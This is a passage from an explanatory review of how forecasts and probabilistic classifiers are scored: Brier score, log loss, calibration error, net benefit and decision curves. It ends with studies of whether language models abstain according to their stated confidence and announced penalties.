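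Whether the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and so is a neutral choice, depends on how the costs are scaled. Ferrer and Ramos set the cost of a false alarm to 1/(1 − c) and of a miss to 1/c, which leaves the threshold at c. On this scale, log loss weights all thresholds equally, and the Brier score gives extreme thresholds less weight. For this reason, they recommend log loss as the default for high-stakes uses. I would limit that recommendation to users who may face very lopsided costs, because I think few others need it.

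### How the measures rank the five forecasters

The table gives five measures for the running example. In the last column a missed infection costs 0.8 and a false alarm 0.2.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | Cost at threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 75% | 0.165 | 0.499 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Exaggerating | 75% | 0.241 | 1.023 | 0.235 | 0.125 |
| Merging | 70% | 0.196 | 0.573 | 0 | 0.100 |
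| Near-miss | 65% | 0.171 | 0.511 | 0.055 | 0.075 |
| Constant | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.100 |

The exact forecaster is never beaten, but each of the other four ties with it in one column.

The exaggerating forecaster is tied for first in accuracy and the near-miss forecaster is fourth, but the near-miss forecaster has a much better Brier score. The near-miss forecaster leads to the wrong decision for group B only at thresholds between 0.40 and 0.51, and for group C only between 0.49 and 0.60. Both ranges are short, but they contain 0.5. The exaggerating forecaster's decisions are all optimal at thresholds between 0.40 and 0.60, but at 78% of all thresholds, including 0.2, it leads to a wrong decision for at least one group.

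The merging forecaster is more accurate than the near-miss forecaster because, at a threshold of 0.5, it is wrong only about group C. Its Brier score is worse because its errors, 0.25 for both A and C, affect decisions over a wider range of thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, the clinic treats everybody whether it uses the merging forecaster or the constant one, so the two perform equally well at that threshold.

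The Brier score and log loss rank the exaggerating and constant forecasters differently. The constant forecaster has lower costs at thresholds from 0.01 to 0.25 and from 0.75 to 0.99, and the exaggerating one has lower costs between 0.25 and 0.75. The Brier score weights all thresholds evenly, which puts the exaggerating forecaster slightly ahead. Log loss gives the outer thresholds more weight, so the constant forecaster scores clearly better.

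Raw scores are hard to interpret, so Ferrer and Ramos divide each score by the score of the best model that ignores its input. In the clinic, that model is the constant forecaster. The exact forecaster has a normalised log loss of 0.72, and the exaggerating one has 1.48. Ferrer and Ramos recommend discarding or recalibrating any model that scores above 1.

Medical researchers often also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen infected patient has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen uninfected one, counting ties as half. The AUC is 0.825 for the exact and exaggerating forecasters, 0.775 for near-miss, 0.713 for merging and 0.5 for constant. It depends only on the order of the forecasts, so dividing every forecast by 100 would not change it. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if the forecasts of an ovarian cancer model were divided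 this way, even women at extremely high risk would be advised against the more thorough operation.

If a model is calibrated, its AUC can also be calculated from an average of costs, as the statistician David Hand showed in 2009. The thresholds in this average are the model's forecasts. For the exact forecaster, the costs at 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.05, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.05, with an average of 0.0875. When half of the patients are infected, the AUC is one minus twice this average, or 0.825. Flores and colleagues object that this makes the assumed harm of missing a cancer depend on the model. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend reporting the AUC because they use it only to describe how well a model separates the two classes, which doesn't involve costs.

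### Expected calibration error and its faults

The *expected calibration error* is the average distance, over all cases, between the forecast and the observed frequency among cases with that forecast. Forecasts rarely repeat in real data, so evaluators use the binned version described earlier.

Calibration error does not penalize giving unlike cases the same forecast, which is why the constant forecaster scores a perfect 0. It can also change enormously after a tiny change in the forecasts. Gopalan and Hu want a measure that stays steady when a forecast of 60% becomes 59.999%, and calibration error does not. Suppose the constant forecaster's 0.5 became 0.499 for groups A and B and 0.501 for C and D. The observed frequencies at these two forecasts are 0.25 and 0.75, so the calibration error would jump from 0 to 0.249. Yet the Brier score would hardly move, and the model would become useful,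 with accuracy rising from 50% to 75%.

Calibration error also depends on the number of bins. With ten equal bins, the near-miss forecaster's 0.49 and 0.51 are in different bins, and its calibration error is 0.055. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, both forecasts are in the middle bin. The average forecast and the observed frequency there are both 0.5, so the calibration error is 0, even though the model's forecasts for half of the patients are wrong and lower its accuracy by ten points.

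Narrow bins cause the opposite problem, because they can make a calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a bin holds ten cases, each with a true probability of 0.5, the observed frequency will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average through chance alone. In a simulation with 400 cases, Ferrer and Ramos found that the usual calculation gave a small but nonzero calibration error for a model that was perfectly calibrated by construction.

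With several classes, the usual version of calibration error checks only the probability of the top class, so it can miss errors in the other probabilities, which matter whenever costs are unequal. The size of a calibration error is also hard to interpret. On one speech data set, Ferrer and Ramos found a calibration error of 0.086 (0.018 in the top-class version), which seems small. But the model's normalised log loss was 1.97, almost twice that of a model that ignores the input, and a simple recalibration reduced it to 0.008.

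Their alternative is to recalibrate the model using data other than the test cases and report how much the score improves, which they call the *calibration loss*. For the exaggerating forecaster, it is 0.524, or 51% of the log loss. The result depends on the recalibration method, and a poor method can make a badly calibrated model look well calibrated. In one of their simulations, the calibration loss measured with temperature scaling did not reveal a severe miscalibration caused by wrong base rates, because a single temperature cannot correct that kind of error.

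### The worst decision problem

None of this measures how much harm miscalibration could do to a user whose payoffs the evaluator does not know. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) introduced a measure that does, the *calibration decision loss*. It is the largest loss, over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1, that a user suffers by taking the forecasts at face value instead of making the best possible use of them.

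For the near-miss forecaster, the calibration decision loss is between 0.10, the loss at equal costs, and 0.11, the general upper bound of twice the calibration error. The exaggerating forecaster has no loss at equal costs but a large one in some other problems. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and a referral 0.979. All of this forecaster's predictions are within 0.02 of 0 or 1, so a clinic that believed them would never refer anybody and would average 0.75 per patient. Referring everybody would average 0.979. The calibration decision loss is therefore at least 0.229, and the general bound limits it to 0.47.

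In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) describe the same quantity as the largest possible gain, under any bounded proper score, from replacing each forecast with another number. Up to constant factors, it lies between the expected calibration error and its square. It is zero for every calibrated model, so it also cannot distinguish the exact forecaster from the constant one.

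Nobody can estimate calibration decision loss directly from a finite sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* gives an example. Suppose a calibrated model's forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, no two forecasts will be identical, so in hindsight one can replace each forecast with the actual outcome. This reduces the squared error by at least 1/9 however large the sample, even though the true calibration decision loss is 0.

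One solution is to allow only some replacements. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the measure becomes possible to estimate if the replacements never reverse the order of the forecasts, or do so only in a limited way. Requiring the replacements to change gradually with the forecast isn't enough. However, the restricted measure can miss real losses, such as half of the near-miss forecaster's loss at equal costs.

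The 2026 paper instead allows every replacement but has the user round each forecast before acting on it, to about ten levels for a test set of 1,000 cases and a hundred for a million. With this rounding, even a binned calibration error gives a valid limit on the user's loss, and its estimation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size. The paper's own measure, which blurs the edges of the bins, does better still. I find rounding the more natural fix, since hardly anyone would treat a patient differently at 0.412 and 0.413.

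### Net benefit and plausible ranges of thresholds

Doctors often have a good idea of the relevant threshold. Van Calster and colleagues use the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors commonly perform the more extensive operation when this probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for each cancer treated. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced a range of acceptable thresholds from 5% to 40%.

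*Net benefit* measures a model at one such threshold t:

net benefit = share of patients who are true positives − share who are false positives × t/(1 − t).

Net benefit is measured in correctly treated patients, and each false alarm subtracts t/(1 − t) of a patient, or 1/9 at a threshold of 10%. It equals the event's overall frequency minus cost/(1 − t), so at any fixed threshold it ranks models exactly as cost does. Net benefit makes it easy to compare a model with having no model. At a threshold of 0.2 in the clinic, treating everybody has a net benefit of 0.375 and treating nobody has 0. The exact and near-miss forecasters reach 0.406, a gain over treating everybody equivalent to about three more correctly treated patients per hundred with no additional false alarms. The merging and constant forecasters reach 0.375, so they add nothing. The exaggerating one reaches 0.344, so the clinic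 would do better without it. A *decision curve* plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody.

If doctors agree only on a range of thresholds, one can average the cost over that range. Flores and colleagues show that this takes only two Brier scores. First move every forecast outside the range from a to b to the nearer end, and do the same with the labels. Then, with the missing factor of two put back,

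average cost from a to b = (Brier score of the moved forecasts − Brier score of the moved labels) / (2(b − a)).

For a range of 0.1 to 0.3 in the clinic, the exaggerating forecaster's forecasts of 0.01, 0.02, 0.98 and 0.99 become 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3. The two Brier scores are 0.30 and 0.25, so the average cost is 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. The average cost is 0.100 for the merging and constant forecasters and 0.075 for the other two. Like accuracy, this score is proper but not strictly proper, since every forecast above the range counts the same.

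The restricted score is a response to Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), who argued that the Brier score averages over thresholds no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues repeated their simulation with a million patients, 20% of whom had the condition. A highly sensitive test had a Brier score of 0.41, while assuming that nobody was ill scored 0.20, which is much better by this measure because lower scores are better. But at a threshold of 5%, the test had a net benefit of 0.17 and the assumption had a net benefit of 0. When Flores and colleagues limited the Brier score to thresholds from 5% to 20%, the test scored best at 0.12 and the assumption scored worst at 0.35. (These figures are twice the average cost.) The critics were right about the ordinary Brier score, but their objection is to its weights and doesn't apply to scoring rules in general.

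A breast cancer example shows the same reversal on real patients. Guidelines disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a five-year risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model in the ordinary way and another with its internal threshold set to 2%. The second had a worse Brier score (0.0415 against 0.0263), but its score over thresholds from 1.66% to 3% was 18% better.

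Other authors weight the thresholds smoothly. *Weighted Brier Score* uses an asymmetric weighting that peaks where experts expect the threshold to be. Flores and colleagues criticise this because few doctors can specify how sharply the weighting should peak. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies such weights to AI agents that forecast their own success. Giving low thresholds more weight emphasises cases where an agent forecasts success and then fails. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* instead fixes how much each kind of error matters and averages over possible base rates, which suits a hospital that knows how harmful each error is but not how common the disease will be.

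### Whether to check calibration at all

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration measures should serve only to diagnose a model during development, and they see no practical use in reporting the calibration of a model that nobody can change. In their view, a calibration measure has no bearing on which of two models is better, and reporting it alongside accuracy leaves the reader unable to choose when one model is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. In one of their comparisons, between two networks that classify small photographs, the first had a normalised log loss of 0.101 after recalibration. The second was uncalibrated and had a normalised log loss of 0.092, even though a fifth of that was due to miscalibration. It also had lower costs in all three decision problems they tried.

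Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2019 that evaluators must check calibration whenever they test a model on new patients, because doctors and patients act on the predicted probability itself. A formula that overestimates the chance that fertility treatment will succeed gives couples false hope, however well it ranks them. Calibration also tends to fail when a model is used in a new place. One model for coronary artery disease, developed on 5,677 patients at 18 centres, gave risks that were too high and too extreme for 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, with a calibration slope of 0.63. Refitting it on the Innsbruck data corrected this. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery, reports that medical machine-learning studies omit calibration more often than any other performance measure.

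Ferrer and Ramos could answer that a log loss computed in Innsbruck would already include the damage from miscalibration. That is true, but a single score doesn't show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, which a hospital must know before it can correct them. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a hospital that adopts a model can usually recalibrate it or move its threshold, and is then still developing it in Ferrer and Ramos's sense. They seem to me right that calibration should not decide between models, but they go too far in dismissing it for a model that nobody can change, because a patient who reads "70%" on a screen should be able to trust that the outcome occurs in about 70% of such cases.

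A third view is that accuracy is enough when costs are fixed and equal. The identity at the start of this section supports this, as do Ferrer and Ramos, who advise developers to use the application's own cost function when it is well defined. Two of their recalibrated networks had nearly the same normalised log loss, 0.101 and 0.103. The second had a lower normalised error rate, 0.069 against 0.083, but did slightly worse when the program could also reject a case at a small cost. A developer who knows whether the program will be able to reject cases should choose on that basis and ignore the log loss.

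Flores and colleagues reply that equal costs are rare. In prostate cancer screening, a missed cancer can be fatal, and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes impotence. Accuracy counts both errors equally, which few patients would accept, and patients differ in how they weigh them. The costs must also stay equal, because accuracy doesn't show what will happen if they change. Assuming equal costs is correct for uses such as sorting photographs, but a medical or legal user would have to defend the assumption.

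### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues used a language model to read 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Among the papers with yes/no classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 33.6% reported accuracy and 78.8% reported the AUC. Fewer than 15% used proper scores such as the Brier score or log loss. The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, but a stronger language model confirmed the pattern, and the gaps are too large for occasional misreadings to explain.

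The choice of measure can also change how current kinds of model rank. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a test built from questions on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Language models received the same news and market prices and gave a probability for each outcome. The results below cover 1,367 events settled before 11 October 2025, about three quarters of them in sport.

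| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

Of the five models, Grok-4 ranked second on the Brier score and fourth on return. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked third on the Brier score and second on return, and had the lowest calibration error. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the margin of error was about 0.006 on each Brier score and 0.10 on Claude Sonnet 4's return.

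The return measures something different from the other two columns. The betting rule puts one dollar on yes if the model's probability is at least the market price, and on no otherwise. The price is therefore a threshold that varies by question, and the forecast affects the return only through which side of the threshold it falls on. At a price of 0.60, forecasts of 0.61 and 0.99 lead to the same bet. A winning dollar pays $5 on a contract priced at 0.20 and only $1.25 on one priced at 0.80, so a few successful long shots can outweigh many safe bets. All five models lost money on average.

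Four of the five models had a lower calibration error than the market but a worse Brier score. The market's prices matched the observed frequencies slightly less closely, but they probably distinguished better between events that happened and events that did not.

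## Language models: stated confidence and the choice to answer

In the clinic and in Prophet Arena's betting test, a fixed rule turns each forecast into a decision. A language model that answers questions can produce both the forecast and the decision, by stating its confidence in an answer and by either giving the answer or replying "I don't know". No part of the program compares the stated confidence with a threshold, so a model can state a confidence of 10% and answer anyway, or state 90% and abstain.

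### When an answer is worth the risk

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points (λ is the Greek letter lambda), and abstaining scores 0. A wrong answer then costs λ, like a false alarm in the clinic, and withholding a right one forgoes 1 point, like a missed case. By the threshold formula c_FA/(c_FA + c_M), a model should give an answer when the probability p that it is right satisfies

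p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

The threshold is 9% when λ is 0.1, 50% when λ is 1, 75% when λ is 3 and 99% when λ is 100.

Scores at different penalties are hard to compare because a larger penalty makes the losses larger. Dividing all the scores by 1 + λ puts them on a common scale. If τ is the threshold λ/(1 + λ), a right answer then scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ, and abstaining still 0. The expected score for answering is p − τ. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses this scoring from the start, and points out that it gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that the model estimates p accurately.

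### RiskEval

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether language models follow this rule. Their test, RiskEval, covered ten models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n, Llama 4 Maverick, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each prompt gave the scoring, with a penalty between 0.1 and 100, and asked for a numerical confidence, but did not give the threshold.

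The models kept answering almost all the questions as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a program had applied the rule to its stated confidence. The table gives scores on HLE for six of the models, rescaled as above and averaged over penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 91%.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Decisions that matched the rule | Score from own decisions | Score under the rule |
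|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

All ten models would have scored better if they had followed their stated confidence. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't use it.

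The last column shows that this conclusion is too generous to the models on HLE, where the probabilities were at fault as well as the decisions. If a model's stated confidence is calibrated, following the rule does at least as well in expectation as any other policy based on that confidence alone, including always abstaining, which scores zero. Yet all ten models scored below zero under the rule. GPT-5-nano's −0.004 could be chance, but losses of 0.169 or 0.462 show that the stated confidence was far too high on many questions.

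GPT-5-nano's improvement is also less impressive than it looks. Its average confidence was 0.51 and the threshold was at least 0.91, so the rule made it abstain on almost every question. Abstaining that often brings a score close to zero even if the model's confidence is no higher on the questions it gets right.

Agreement between confidence and decisions is also a poor measure of quality. Of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the rule most often but had the worst score under it. Its stated confidence was often high enough for the rule to permit an answer, so its decisions were consistent with its stated probabilities even though those probabilities were wrong.

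The results on GPQA Diamond are better evidence that the decisions alone were at fault. At the same high penalties, GPT-5-mini had a calibration error of only 0.089, but its own decisions scored −0.181, while the rule would have scored 0.007. That is only slightly better than always abstaining, but a perfect model could earn at most 0.09 at these penalties. On GSM8K, where most answers were right, the rule made little difference, and it slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because that model was underconfident.

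The prompt may have made the models abstain less, because it included the instruction to "provide your best answer" even though they were free not to answer. Wang and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to use the confidence when deciding whether to abstain. Behaviour barely changed, but the prompt still included the request for a best answer.

They also acknowledge the limitation that a model's stated confidence may differ from whatever internal estimate affects its decisions. Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure that estimate.

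### Confidence taken from output probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. If a question has four numbered options, the probability the model gives the number it chooses is a kind of confidence that can be measured without asking the model how confident it is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used this measure on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They asked each model 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probabilities, after correcting them by temperature scaling. Then they asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

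GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second round, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence from the first round was the best predictor of when it abstained, with an effect about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or topic. An increase of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. Much of the variation remained unexplained, so GPT-4o tended to abstain when its confidence was low but did not follow a strict threshold.

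Kumaran and colleagues also intervened inside Gemma 3. They took the model's average internal activity on questions where it strongly favoured an answer and subtracted the average on questions where it barely did. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference while the model processed new questions. The abstention rate was 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. Shifting activity in this direction therefore changes how often the model abstains, but the effect may not come from confidence alone. The two sets of questions also differed in how probable the abstain option was, so the shift may partly have changed the model's readiness to answer.

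These findings are compatible with RiskEval because the two studies vary different things. Suppose a model abstains whenever its internal confidence is below 20%, whatever the penalty. Its confidence would then predict its abstentions, as in the study of GPT-4o, but its abstention rate would be the same at a penalty of 0.1 as at 100, as in RiskEval. A model can use its confidence to rank questions without setting the right abstention threshold for the penalty.

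In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues varied the threshold by telling the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given percentage. Abstention rose with the percentage, but GPT-4o did not apply the instruction accurately. When its confidence was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at an instructed threshold of about 46%, where it should always have answered. Stating the threshold as a percentage probably helped the models follow it, since RiskEval's models had to work it out from the penalty.

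The two studies also measured different kinds of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues separately asked each model to rate its own answers in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings correlated with the output probabilities at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and they were worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Each measure still helped to predict abstention when the other was known, so a model's stated confidence captures only part of what affects its decision to answer.

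The choice of models and prompts also matters. The prompt for the round with the abstain option included the warning "it's better to be safe than sorry". Kumaran and colleagues left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions. For the experiment with instructed thresholds, the prompt that worked on GPT-4o produced few abstentions in Gemma 3, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one with the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%. The prompts also instructed every model to answer with a single number, which left no room for reasoning first, although DeepSeek wrote more than that. The study shows how confidence affects abstention in models that do abstain, and RiskEval shows that many models rarely abstain under a plainer prompt.

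### Why right/wrong grading rewards guessing

One explanation for this reluctance is that developers select models by tests that mostly don't reward abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues make this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) about "hallucinations", plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". The penalty λ and the threshold are then both 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave some credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing false statements.

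"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a separate reason why models produce false statements. In its first stage of training, a model learns to imitate text, and some facts in that text follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the paper predicts that the model at this stage will give false answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but it would then score lower on the standard tests.

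*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

The article also shows how scoring by accuracy can discourage a useful fix. Kalai and colleagues had four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, because some of the discarded answers were right. With a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, included in the prompt, the same fix raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The other three models showed the same pattern.

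The incentive to guess follows from the arithmetic and is hard to dispute. It is less clear how much of the guessing in current models results from this incentive, since nobody has trained two otherwise identical models under the two kinds of grading throughout development.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but stating the grading in each question. In the 2025 version, the prompt asks for an answer only if the model is more than t confident, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is the rule above solved for the penalty. The paper mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, where the formula gives 3. The *Nature* article uses 3, and mostly replaces the penalty with an equivalent reward of t points for abstaining.

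When the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, test designers who choose different penalties can favor different models, some cautious and some bold. Stating the threshold makes it possible for one model to be best at every threshold by changing how often it abstains. Testing at many thresholds is the threshold sweep applied to language models, so if a model decided optimally at all of them, its decisions would reveal its probability of being right on each question.

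Some test designers now penalise errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for example, scores a wrong answer below an abstention. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely specify a threshold when they ask a question, which is a drawback of tests that state one. Good performance on such a test would show that a model can adjust its caution on request, but not that it chooses a suitable level unprompted.

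The four models in the *Nature* article responded to the stated grading. With a penalty of 1, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, and all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they still answered too often.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a larger effect from announcing a reward for abstaining. Their prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above 0.7. It also asked the model to state its confidence and listed principles such as truthfulness and humility. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered about 97% of questions without special instructions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the new prompt it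 answered 56%, and 36% of its answers were wrong. Zong and colleagues then forced it to guess on the questions it had declined, and found that it had withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones.

For GPT-5 mini, a program that kept the same number of answers but chose those with the highest stated confidence had an error rate of 32%, lower than that of the model's own choices. But for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B, the model's own choices did better.

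### High abstention without a working threshold

A model may abstain often just because the prompt contains the word "abstain". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and on some larger ones. The prompts used the *Nature* article's wording, with and without an extra line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained.

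| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | Rule only, t = 0.9 | With extra line, t = 0.5 | With extra line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 versions | 24 | 19 | 93 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80 | 68 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66 | 66 | 79 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 | 59 | 88 | 92 |

The extra line had a large effect and the threshold almost none. Without the line, the 12 versions on average abstained slightly less at the stricter threshold, when they should have abstained more. A model with fixed beliefs that declines a question at one threshold must also decline it at every higher one, but Moon found that one version of OLMo 3 violated this on 40% of its questions.

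The flat abstention rates with the extra line are harder to interpret, because a model that assigned almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right should abstain at all these thresholds, and OLMo 3 was right on only 32% of the questions where it abstained at t = 0.5. Moon's next experiment avoided this problem with a prompt that gave each model its own answer, the chance that it was right, and the rule. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt posed the same choice without an actual question. Qwen3-14B scored much higher, at 0.46 on its own answers, but raising the threshold changed its abstention in the ordinary test by only about 3 percentage points.

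Moon also moved the decision outside the model. A program asked each model whether its answer was correct, recalibrated the probability of "yes" by isotonic regression, and gave the answer only if the result exceeded t. At t = 0.5, this method answered 46% of the questions and clearly beat the prompt with the extra line, but at t = 0.75 it did no better than that prompt. When the recalibration used questions from one set and the test used another, the method could score lower than always abstaining. A program can therefore apply the threshold perfectly and still lose points because its probabilities are wrong.

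Developers can also train the model, either with the scoring-rule rewards that Damani and colleagues used for stated confidence or with a direct reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

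Moon's attempt to train OLMo 3 to follow thresholds was less successful. After training on examples at 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. Training at four thresholds mostly fixed this, and the model answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when the sentence "Keep your reply to a few words" was added to the prompt, this version answered 93% of questions again. Moon trained only small models, and none of these studies tested the strongest models released later in 2026, which may follow stated thresholds better.
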